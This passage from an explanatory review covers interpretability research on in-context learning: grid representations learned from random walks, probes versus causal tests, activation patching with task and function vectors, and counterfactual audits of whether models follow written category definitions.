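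They measured the fit with Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between the hidden states of neighbouring words:

energy = sum over neighbouring pairs of (distance between their hidden states)²

Lepori and colleagues divide this by the same sum over all pairs, so that merely shrinking every distance doesn't improve the result. They also use distance correlation, which compares the distances between hidden states with the number of steps between the words on the grid. Here is how both work for the top left corner of the grid, if each hidden state had only two numbers:

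| | Early in the walk | After a long walk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| apple | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| bird | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| house | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| milk | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Squared distances, four neighbouring pairs | 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| Squared distances, all six pairs | 8 | 8 |
| Normalised energy | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Distance correlation | −0.5 | 1 |

In Park and colleagues' experiments, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to make valid predictions.

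When a prompt arranged the days of the week in a ring in shuffled order, the usual order still dominated the model's hidden states, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth directions of variation. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order anyway.

In a small causal test, which they call preliminary, they also shifted the current word's hidden state along the two main directions to the position of another word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift. So the grid directions have some influence on the next word, at least under this fairly crude intervention.

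### A map or a by-product of copying

A model can continue a random walk without a map. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, "bird" is a valid next word when "apple" appears again. Transformers have a well-known mechanism for this, the induction circuit. Some of its attention heads add information about the previous word to each word's hidden state, and others use that information to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current word.

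Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that this mechanism explains both the accuracy and the grid. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the 32 heads that most resembled induction heads reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, while disabling 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. The grid in the hidden states remained without those induction heads, but it broke down when Arditi disabled the 32 strongest previous-word heads. This makes sense because the previous word in a random walk is always a neighbour, so mixing each word with the one before it pulls neighbours together. Arditi took 16 random vectors, added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, and got a clear grid after one round.

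On this account, the grid is a side effect of how the model copies. Arditi acknowledges that this doesn't fit well with the grid becoming clear only late in the prompt, since the previous-word heads work from the start.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that language models do more than copy from their prompts. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a mixture of walks on a grid and on a ring, and found both shapes in the hidden states at once, in separate directions. They then took the last word's hidden state from a prompt with one shape and inserted it into a prompt with the other. In late layers this almost completely transferred the model's preference for the first shape, including for pairs of neighbours that the second prompt had never shown. But the first prompt may well have shown those pairs, and by a late layer the inserted state may already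 contain the next-word prediction.

In their other intervention, which is harder to dismiss, they computed the average difference between hidden states in grid prompts and ring prompts, and added it to the hidden states of new ring prompts. This produced about 45% of the full shift in preference towards the grid, whereas random directions had almost no effect. The intervention had a much weaker effect on particular pairs that the prompt hadn't shown. They conclude that the model both copies from the prompt and represents the overall structure.

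*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) makes copying harder. Each position on a hidden 4-by-4 grid has four words, and the prompt shows one of them at random each time the walk reaches that position. The experiment tests transitions that never appeared in the prompt, which a model can't predict by repeating word pairs. The paper concludes that the model had learned the hidden grid, so copying probably accounts for much of what Park and colleagues saw, but not all of it.

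### When the model has to use the grid

A model that has a map of the grid should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk. Lepori and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B) and OLMo 2 13B. They used grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. For the lines, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours.

The first test delays the prediction. In one version, the walk is at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues it. In the other, the walk is in the user's message, and the model has to give the next word in its reply, after a few formatting tokens. The models were reliable in the first version and struggled in the second, although their hidden states reflected the layout about equally well in both. Walks of 1,500 words didn't help. Induction circuits would explain this result, because in the second version the last token before the answer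 is a formatting token, and looking up what followed that token earlier doesn't help predict the next word of the walk.

The second test, adaptive world modelling, requires the model to apply a rule to the layout. After the walk, the prompt gives examples such as "apple → box" and "milk → math", then gives "opera" for the model to complete. On the grid above, the rule is to go two steps down, so the answer is "phone". The words are arbitrary, so the model can work out the rule only if it represents their positions on the grid.

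On the small grid, the models got about 40% right, both for this rule and for a rule of one step down. That sounds like partial success until one works out what guessing would achieve. With a one-step rule, the answer is always a neighbour of the word in question, so a model could pick any word it has seen next to it. Lepori and colleagues calculated how often this would succeed:

| Layout | Correct by guessing a neighbour, one-step rule |
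| --- | --- |
| Line of 16 words | 53.3% |
| Line of 25 words | 52.1% |
| 4-by-4 grid | 33.3% |
| 5-by-5 grid | 31.2% |

Guessing a neighbour doesn't work for the two-step rule, but a model can still narrow down the answer by elimination. On a 4-by-4 grid, only eight pairs of words fit that rule, and no word appears in more than one pair. The prompt shows six pairs, which use 12 of the 16 words, and the question uses another. A model that avoids these words has three candidates left and a one in three chance of being right. Either way, 40% is only slightly better than a strategy that ignores the map.

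Accuracy was much higher when the prompt listed each word with its coordinates, and some models exceeded 75% on the small grid. Their lower accuracy without the coordinates was therefore not simply a failure to work out the rule.

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt described the grid outright. When asked what structure was behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, though they weren't graded on whether they could place the words on it.

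### What the word "inert" rests on

Lepori and colleagues call the representations largely inert because the models encode the grid in their hidden states and can apply the rule to a grid described to them, but fail when they have to apply the rule to the encoded grid. They also found that the hidden states for the same words reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk, as if the structure had not carried over.

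This is an argument by elimination. They inferred that the models weren't using the grid, but didn't test this by altering the hidden states and checking that the answers stayed the same. If Arditi is right about where most of the grid shape comes from, the models may not have had much of a map to use. The models would then have failed because they lacked the structure, and the measures of fit would have made it look as if they had it.

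Information can affect a model's output scores without changing its final answer, so a probe that is more accurate than the model's answers has not necessarily found knowledge the model fails to use. Suppose the shop's assistant always gives "refuse" a score of 5, and gives "approve" a score of 4 when the customer is entitled to a refund and 1 otherwise. It refuses everybody. A probe on its hidden states could identify who is entitled every time, but so could anyone who looked at the score for "approve". *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses a counterexample of this kind to argue that researchers should compare probes with the model's full scores as well as its final answers.

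A more direct way to test whether a model uses the information a probe has found is to remove that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces this method, amnesic probing, to work from 2021 and explains that the removal should be complete and leave unrelated information intact. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) applies a similar test to networks trained on sequences of balanced brackets. Probes could detect how deeply a bracket was nested, even in unfamiliar sequences, but removing the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on the networks' behaviour.

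Models also differ in how much they use the information that probes find. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), researchers could decode a word's broader category from the hidden states of all four models they tested. Changing that information considerably affected Llama 3.1 8B's predictions but often had little effect on Qwen3 14B's. A probing result from one model is weak evidence about what another model uses.

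Lenses, a newer kind of tool, translate a hidden state into words. The Jacobian lens does this by estimating how small changes in the state would affect the output. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) classes lenses as observational tools that cannot establish a mechanism on their own, so their results still need further tests.

### Replies, and a rerun on 2026 models

One objection to Lepori and colleagues is that their task is artificial, since customers don't ask a shop's assistant to infer a floor plan from a list of words. A handbook states its rules, which is closer to the version with coordinates, where the models did much better. The result is more worrying for a shop that supplies only an archive of past decisions and expects the assistant to infer the policy from them.

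A reasoning model may also keep the structure in its written text. It could write "apple is next to bird and house" and build the map line by line, and a probe on the original walk would miss this. The evidence is mixed. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often worsened its results, but turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes greatly improved them.

The frontier models in the study also date from 2025. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the two-step task, but placed up to 32 solved demonstrations before the real question, each with its own walk, examples and answer. The words were in different places in each demonstration, so a model couldn't copy the answer but could learn what sort of problem it had to solve.

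Demonstrations raised accuracy in all nine models tested, even when the demonstrations used layouts of a different shape. Yet in the open models that were probed, the probe's score for the final walk hardly changed. The grid was equally readable whether the model did badly or well, so the score didn't indicate whether the model could do the task. The demonstrations did change where the grid lay in the hidden states, so a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them.

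To test use, they repeatedly erased the grid information and compared the damage with that from erasing an equally large random part of the hidden states. For Qwen3 4B on the small grid, the results were roughly these:

| Average fall in the probability of the right answer | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid information erased | 11% | 10% |
| Random part erased | 20% | 5% |

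Erasing the grid did more harm, relative to the random erasure, when the prompt contained demonstrations. This was true in all 15 combinations of three Qwen3 models and five layouts, and statistically significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues take this as evidence that demonstrations make the model rely more on the grid, though still only partly. The table gives reason for some caution, because in this case the change came entirely from the random erasure becoming less harmful. The damage from erasing the grid itself grew in only eight of the 15 combinations.

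Elimination also explains much of the improvement. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the final walk, which destroys the information about the layout, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. The closed models in the study (Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) did clearly worse, so they must have been using the layout. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1 Terra got more than 80% right, even with its reasoning turned off and only a one-word answer allowed.

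At least one 2026 model can therefore use a layout that is implied but never stated, without writing anything down, if the prompt first shows it how such problems work. Demonstrations from other settings also improved smaller open models' scores at choosing the next action on an unfamiliar website. A shop could try this by showing its assistant other shops' handbooks, each with a few correctly decided cases, before showing it the shop's own handbook.

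## What happens when task representations are moved between prompts

Matsutani and colleagues erased the grid from a model's hidden states and checked whether its answers got worse. Researchers can also insert activity that a prompt would not produce by itself. Suppose the prompt is only "Egypt:" and they insert activity from a prompt about the capitals of other countries. If the model then answers "Cairo", the inserted activity must have specified the task.

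The basic technique is activation patching:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and save its activity at one place, for example the last token's hidden state at layer 14.
2. Run the model on a target prompt, and overwrite the activity at the same place with the saved numbers.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the answer with the one the model gives without the change.

The model's weights and the wording of the target prompt stay the same, so any change in the answer comes from the inserted activity. Unlike a successful probe, a successful patch therefore shows that the later layers respond to the information.

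### Replacing the demonstrations with one hidden state

In October 2023, two groups independently reported that they could move a whole task this way. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right answer is "Yellow". They suspected that the model turns the demonstrations into a compact state and then applies that state to "Corn".

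To test this, they put an unrelated word, "Plum", in place of "Corn" and saved the hidden state of the final arrow at a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the arrow's hidden state with the saved one, which they call a task vector. Because the vector came from a prompt without "Corn", it couldn't already contain the answer for that word.

The experiments covered 18 simple tasks and seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. When the task vector replaced the demonstrations, the models kept about 80 to 90% of their usual accuracy. With neither the vector nor the demonstrations, they reached only 10 to 20%.

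In another experiment, they left the demonstrations for one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for a different task:

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Inserted vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, nothing inserted | Accuracy on the inserted task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next letter (a → b) | Upper case (a → A) | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
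| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The models mostly did the inserted task, even though they still had access to the demonstrations. Every answer was a single token long. Hendel and colleagues don't explain how the model forms the vector or how later layers use it.

### Building a function vector from attention heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced tasks to particular attention heads. For example, they studied the task of naming a country's capital in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 448 heads.

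1. **Average.** They run the model on many prompts like "Peru: Lima, France: Paris, Japan:" and keep the ones it answers correctly. For each head, they average its output at the last token. The particular countries should largely average out, which leaves what the prompts have in common.
2. **Measure the effect.** They shuffle the answers, so that a prompt might read "Peru: Tokyo, France: Lima, Japan: Paris, Egypt:". The prompt still contains countries and capitals, but they no longer match. They replace one head's output with its average from the first step and record how much the probability of "Cairo" rises.
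3. **Choose heads.** They repeat this for every head, average the effects over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effects (10 in GPT-J, 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2).
4. **Sum.** They add up the chosen heads' average outputs for the task. The result is the function vector.
5. **Insert.** They add the function vector to the last token's hidden state in a bare query such as "Egypt:", about a third of the way through the layers.

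Steps two and four as formulas:

effect of a head = P(Cairo | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(Cairo | shuffled prompt)

function vector for a task = sum over the chosen heads of (head's average output on prompts for that task)

Suppose the model had only three heads with two numbers each, and gave "Cairo" a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt:

| Head | Average output on capital prompts | P(Cairo) after replacement | Effect |
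| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, 0) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B | (1, 3) | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| C | (4, −1) | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Heads A and B have the largest effects, so the function vector is (2, 0) + (1, 3) = (3, 3). It excludes head C, which is very active but contributes almost nothing to the answer. The chosen heads are the same for every task, but their average outputs differ, so each task has its own vector.

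Averaged over six tasks, including capitals, antonyms and translation into French, the results were:

| Prompt | GPT-J | Llama 2 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare query | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Bare query with function vector | 57.5% | 83.8% |
| Shuffled demonstrations | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| Shuffled demonstrations with function vector | 90.8% | 96.5% |

Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model already answered correctly after ten proper demonstrations, so the percentages measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

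The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but continued it with Amsterdam when given the country-capital vector. The antonym vector raised how often the model completed "The word 'x' means" with the word's opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%.

### More than a list of likely answers

When Todd and colleagues converted the country-capital vector directly into words, the top five were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. Perhaps the vector only makes all capitals more likely, and the word "Egypt" in the prompt determines which one the model picks.

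To check whether a function vector works simply by making certain words more likely, Todd and colleagues built a substitute vector that gave the same top 100 words with nearly the same probabilities. On capitals, the substitute scored 58.1% and the real vector 83.2%, so the simple explanation may explain a good part of that result. On antonyms, the substitute scored 4.8% and the real vector 48.2%. The real vectors also lost most of their effect when inserted in late layers. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers later layers to perform the task rather than performing it itself.

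They also tried to build a vector for a new task by arithmetic. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the task is to name the capital of the last country:

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

The vectors on the right come from tasks with the answers "France", "Rome" and "Italy", and the new vector should produce "Paris". In GPT-J, the new vector gave the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model saw ten demonstrations of the combined task. But the same arithmetic for translating the last word into French gave 6%, compared with 45% with demonstrations. Todd and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic works when picking a word and transforming it are separate steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because translating the last word seems to separate into those steps just as well.

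### Instructions and demonstrations mostly use different heads

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) examined whether instructions and demonstrations lead to the same internal state. They extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city".

An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they made the uninformative prompt for the second step by replacing the instruction with other text of similar length and probability. This text could be random tokens, a passage of real prose or an instruction for a different task. They otherwise followed the original method, on about 50 simple tasks and with the top 20 heads.

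In the best models, adding an instruction vector to a bare query raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The instruction vectors came mostly from different heads than the demonstration vectors. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations shared 7 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and only 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Even the overlap of 4 is unlikely to be chance, because two random selections of 20 from Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average.

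Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, as one would expect if they carried different information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the gain came from the stronger intervention.

Instruction vectors were much more effective in post-trained models, so Davidson and colleagues inserted vectors from these models into the corresponding base models. Three base models did nearly as well as their post-trained versions, while the Llama 3.2 models gained nothing or got slightly worse. Where the transfer worked, the base model could evidently carry out the task once it had the vector, so post-training had mainly improved the model's ability to turn the written instruction into that vector. This supports the elicitation view, at least for familiar tasks such as naming antonyms and capitals.

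### Heads whose output names the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, instead used a lens to convert each head's output into words and selected heads whose words described the task. One head in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B gives "cities" and "towns" after "The capital city of Japan is". It does the same after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", although that prompt contains neither "city" nor "capital". When the question is which company makes a product, the same head gives "companies".

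A head counts as a lexical task head if its top ten words include at least one word from a list of task descriptions on at least 10% of the prompts of a given style. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations.

The criterion is lenient, so the patching results matter more. Yang and colleagues averaged these heads' activity over complete prompts, scaled the average and inserted it into bare queries like "Japan:". This recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Activity from instructions and from demonstrations had similar effects. Activity from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not help the model name Japan's capital.

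Yang and colleagues measured a different set of heads from Davidson and colleagues, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the right answer, averaged over all tasks, and kept the top 20. Yang and colleagues chose heads separately for each task by the content of their output, with no fixed limit on the number. They found little overlap between their lexical heads and the top 20 function-vector heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

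A model may therefore use partly separate heads for instructions and demonstrations, while other heads name the task in both cases. For a task where the lexical heads recover only 10% of the performance, other parts of the model presumably account for most of it. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes a similar pattern across six instruction-following tasks, which shared a general organisation but few of their top heads and neurons.

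Measuring heads one at a time can also miss part of the mechanism, because parts of a model can have a joint effect that none of them has alone (*Patches of Nonlinearity*, 2026). Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have missed a common representation. Yang and colleagues may have found one, but only for tasks with simple names. They leave open whether lexical heads matter for tasks that no single word describes, such as applying the rule "30 days from delivery unless the item was on sale".

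### Why small changes of wording matter

People often find that two prompts with the same meaning give very different results. In Yang and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the same antonym questions varied by up to a factor of four depending on the prompt. They attribute much of this variation to how strongly the prompt activates the lexical task heads.

These heads influence a second group, retrieval heads, whose output contains possible answers. For Japan, retrieval heads may output "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos", and a strong signal for "capital city" favours "Tokyo". If the signal is weak, the model may answer by free association. For example, when asked who made the Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, it sometimes gives the film's title instead of "Dodge".

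Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical heads, and more strongly. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number of active heads or the strength of their output rose with accuracy as the prompt included more demonstrations. This resembles the Bayesian account, in which each demonstration adds evidence for a task. Yang and colleagues also replaced the lexical heads' activity in failed prompts with a scaled-up average from successful ones. Some of these prompts then produced the right answer, and more retrieval heads had that answer among their top words.

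A prompt can also activate the wrong task. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the second demonstration could name either the producer or the country, and the model answers "America". Lists of numbers show the problem more clearly:

| Demonstrations | Rules that fit | How often the model chose the even number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4 | Choose the even number | 94% |
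| [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4 | Choose the even number, or choose the first | 0% |

Yang and colleagues count the second row as a failure, but their demonstrations are ambiguous, and choosing the first number is just as reasonable.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) tested three Pythia models on two families of rules. Some candidate function-vector heads raised the probability of the correct answer, while others lowered it even when the prompt was clear. Disabling the heads that lowered it improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on new prompts. The effects of the two groups can nearly cancel out, so a small total effect doesn't mean that the individual heads have little effect.

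The activation account explains where a badly worded prompt goes wrong, but not why one wording activates the heads less than another. The weak activation might result from an earlier failure to recognise the task. The successful repairs also used amplified activity, and too much amplification damages the output. When Yang and colleagues inserted activity from heads that name the programming language Python, moderate amplification made a model switch from JavaScript to Python about 90% of the time. With stronger amplification, the model repeated "Python Python" instead.

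### When the representation appears

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested whether a model works out the task early in the prompt and then keeps a representation of it. Their prompts consisted of alternating "Q:" and "A:" lines. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the main experiments on Qwen3.

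A separate probe was trained at each formatting token to tell which of 14 tasks the prompt contained. After the first complete example, the probes identified the task almost perfectly at nearly every token. However, patching the hidden state from a formatting token into the same position in a bare query worked reliably only for the colon after "A", immediately before the answer. Hidden states from the other formatting tokens restored almost no accuracy in most tasks.

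Li and colleagues conclude that the model keeps an inert representation of which task it is doing and forms an active one just before it answers.

A hidden state that can't set up the task in a new prompt may still help in the original one, because attention heads at the final colon can collect information from it. "Inert" may therefore be too strong a word. When Li and colleagues moved states between different kinds of tokens, some of the states partly restored the task, so the two kinds of representation overlap.

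In 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors from prompts with more demonstrations worked better. The exceptions were two counting tasks, in which the model has to say how many items in a short list are colours or fruits. The models got much better at counting with more demonstrations, but even vectors from prompts with 32 demonstrations restored less than half of the accuracy that the full prompt gave. Li and colleagues suggest that counting depends on intermediate results, which the model may spread over several tokens and layers.

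The effect also faded in longer answers. If a prompt called for different operations on successive words, the vector from the final colon usually represented only the first. Representations of the later operations appeared at the commas before their answers, although patching the commas alone didn't restore the whole task. A refund reply could similarly require the model to decide whether the customer qualifies, then calculate a deadline, then choose a return address. Li and colleagues advise people who steer models not to assume that the model keeps one stable representation of the task throughout.

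### Rules that do not fit into one vector

A single vector can't transfer some quite simple rules between prompts. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like one demonstration that combines all the demonstrations in the prompt. They then work out what a simplified transformer could learn from a single demonstration if it learns by gradient descent, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

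With only one demonstration, the sum over demonstrations has a single term. If its input is x and its answer y, the prediction for a new input z is

prediction = y × (x · z)

up to a constant factor, where x · z is a single number that measures how similar the two inputs are. Every prediction is therefore y multiplied by some number, and all predictions lie along the same line.

A task that flips the case of letters turns "a" into "A" and "A" into "a". If the network represents "a" as (1, 0) and "A" as (0, 1), it has to output (0, 1) for "a" and (1, 0) for "A". These outputs point in different directions, so the formula can't produce both. It can handle a two-way task only if x and y are equal or exact opposites. Copying meets the first condition, and antonyms may come close to meeting the second.

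Dong and colleagues compared this prediction with the behaviour of Llama 7B, using ten demonstrations:

| Task | Demonstrations in the prompt | Task vector only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% |
| Upper to lower case | 100% | 99% |
| Flip the case, both directions mixed | 100% | 55% |
| Copy a letter | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |

With the task vector, the model could find the right letter but chose its case roughly at random. The failure occurred where the theory predicted it, even though real transformers are far more complicated than the simplified one. Inserting several vectors helped only a little. On two-way tasks in Llama 13B, a prompt with four demonstrations scored 67.2% without a vector, 70.4% with one vector and 72.5% with a vector at every arrow.

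Llama 7B flipped cases perfectly with an ordinary prompt, so the limitation is in the vector. The refund rule also has exceptions and branches, so failing to find a working vector for it wouldn't show that the assistant hasn't learned the rule.

### Familiar tasks and small models

A function vector for capitals can work only if the model knows the capitals. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) examined how far function vectors depend on what the model knows, using 12 tasks and six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average difference between hidden states with and without demonstrations. When vectors worked at all for a task, they usually worked almost as well in prompts worded differently.

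The better a model did on a task without help, the better the vector worked, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. The vectors' success rate at naming a word's category was 90% in base Gemma 2 9B and 8.5% in base Llama 3.1 8B. Nadaf concludes that function vectors redirect abilities models already have. The success rates are somewhat inflated, because Nadaf reports results for the best layer and strength, and because the test prompts already named the task, as in "The opposite of hot is".

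Nadaf also found that in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, a vector worked even though a lens couldn't detect the right answer at any layer of the unaided model. A more powerful probe detected it in five of those ten. Failing to read an answer from a hidden state is therefore weak evidence that the model can't produce it.

Most of these experiments used tasks with answers of one or a few words. All of them used open models, the only kind that outsiders can patch, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. Newer work still relies on small models. For example, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) studies Gemma 2 and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues included two Qwen3 models that reason before they answer.

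For a rule with several parts, it also matters which parts the vector carries. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) points out that finding task information in hidden states doesn't show which components of a concept the model has recovered, or whether it has picked up irrelevant ones too. A vector from the shop's handbook might carry "this is a refund decision" and "lean towards approval" without carrying the date from which to count. The word tasks can't reveal such a gap. They also rarely require a model to go against what it learned in pretraining, since answers like Cairo for Egypt's capital are the usual ones, whereas most shops would not give 10 April as the deadline for the lamp.

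## Tests that set written rules against a model's habits

Researchers can test whether a model would follow a rule that contradicts what it learned in pretraining, as the shop's refund rule does, by changing the text the model receives and comparing its answers. Naming capitals can't show this. Comparing answers doesn't require access to hidden states, so the method also works on closed models.

### Making the sources of an answer disagree

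Ordinary accuracy can't separate rule-following from habit, however large the test set, because category names, definitions and worked examples usually point to the same answer. A test can separate them by changing one source and leaving the others alone. If the definition now calls for one label and the familiar name suggests another, the model's answer shows whether its behaviour matches the definition or the name. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) makes a similar comparison for small models, pairing the usual instruction for a familiar task with one that departs from it in a well-defined way. A model that succeeds only with the usual instruction may be able to do the task without following the instruction.

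In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed a convention behind familiar tasks, for instance by asking for sums in base 9 instead of base 10. Models including GPT-4 kept some of their ability but did much worse than on the usual versions. In the same year, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave models a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and asked them to translate. The models had some success. Aycock and colleagues (2024) then tested the book's explanations separately from its translated example sentences, and traced almost all of the benefit to the examples rather than the written rules.

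### Reassigning the definitions in a codebook

In November 2026, Mishra and colleagues applied the method to three codebooks from political science. CCC covers protests in the United States and has eight categories, BFRS covers political violence in Pakistan and has 12, and Manifesto covers sentences from party platforms and has 49. The researchers moved every definition, with its wording unchanged, to a different label. They call this a counterfactual audit.

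Here is how it works in a made-up codebook with three categories:

| Label | Original definition | Reassigned definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MARCH | People walk a route together | People gather in one place to hear speakers |
| RALLY | People gather in one place to hear speakers | People keep a silent watch |
| VIGIL | People keep a silent watch | People walk a route together |

A news report describes 200 teachers walking from the station to the town hall. Human coders labelled it MARCH. In the reassigned codebook, the definition that fits the report belongs to VIGIL, so a model that follows the definitions would answer VIGIL. The audit counts MARCH as keeping the original label, RALLY as choosing another label, and any answer outside the codebook's list of labels as invalid. Definition adherence is the share of answers that follow the reassigned definitions.

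The table below gives the results for Mistral 7B, averaged over ten reassignments and 1,000 documents per codebook. The last column is the adherence expected from picking labels at random.

| Codebook | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Another label | Invalid | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCC | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% | 12.5% |
| BFRS | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% | 8.3% |
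| Manifesto | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% | 2.0% |

Adherence was close to chance, but the model didn't simply ignore the definitions. With the ordinary BFRS codebook, Mistral's weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 0.55. After the reassignment, the model chose the original label only 21% of the time. The two measures aren't identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the moved definitions changed the model's answers, mostly to labels that neither version of the codebook supported.

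Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times larger, did somewhat better. In a smaller test with 200 documents per codebook and one reassignment, it followed the definition in 24.5% of cases on both CCC and BFRS, and in none on Manifesto.

### Fine-tuning on past labels

Mishra and colleagues then trained a LoRA adapter for each codebook on Mistral 7B and on Llama 3.1 8B, using between 4,710 and 20,978 human-labelled documents. In all six cases, scores on the ordinary codebook improved, and agreement with the original labels in the audit rose by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points.

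Definition adherence didn't rise reliably. It fell by three to four points on CCC in both models and showed no clear change in three other cases. It rose by 2.0 points for Llama on Manifesto, but agreement with the original labels rose more there, by 4.6 points.

This result is roughly what one would expect from the training data, because every example used the original pairing of labels and meanings, so nothing rewarded the model for checking the definitions. Fine-tuning might still teach a model to follow definitions if a developer trained it on many codebooks with different reassignments, where only the definitions predict the right label, but the study didn't test this. A more common case is a shop that trains its assistant on several thousand old decisions and later rewrites its handbook. The assistant may then be more likely to apply the old rule than it was before training, even though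 it scores very well on old cases.

### Familiar names and new boundaries

The audit sets a written definition against a category name the model already knows. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on classifying what one actor did to another in political news. With a codebook of short definitions, they got 61% right. Their weighted F1 was still 0.57 when placeholders such as LABEL_1 replaced the category names, but only 0.11 when the familiar names were paired with the wrong definitions. So these models could use a definition fairly well if the label meant nothing to them.

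The paper acknowledges that the comparison is flawed because some of the original names remained in the instructions and in other definitions, giving the models contradictory guidance. Mishra and colleagues found a similar effect on CCC in a test that swapped only two definitions and kept the old labels on the worked examples. Replacing the category names with neutral identifiers raised Mistral's score from 0.22 to 0.48. The same change added only 0.03 on BFRS.

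More detail in the codebook didn't help with the conflict. Worked examples and rules for difficult cases raised the four models' average score on the ordinary task, but their score with swapped names was 0.08, slightly lower than with the short definitions. Reversing the order of the entries in the detailed codebook changed 21.2% of the answers, although accuracy only went from 62% to 63%.

The refund rule, however, moves a boundary and doesn't rename anything. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested a closer case. They used collections of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless under different official definitions, and gave nine models a definition from a different collection. The models moved the boundary in the direction the text called for. Definitions that required an attack on a group, such as a race or religion, led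 them to mark 7 to 12 percentage points too few comments as toxic, while broad definitions led them to mark 9 to 13 points too many.

Additional definitions, examples or automatically tuned prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models made when they had just the task's name. For errors made with a stated confidence above 90%, the figure was 20.8%. Models also did better on a task when their own explanation of "toxic" was close to the official definition. Their stated confidence averaged between 85% and 91% under every definition, right or wrong, so it did not reveal a mismatch.

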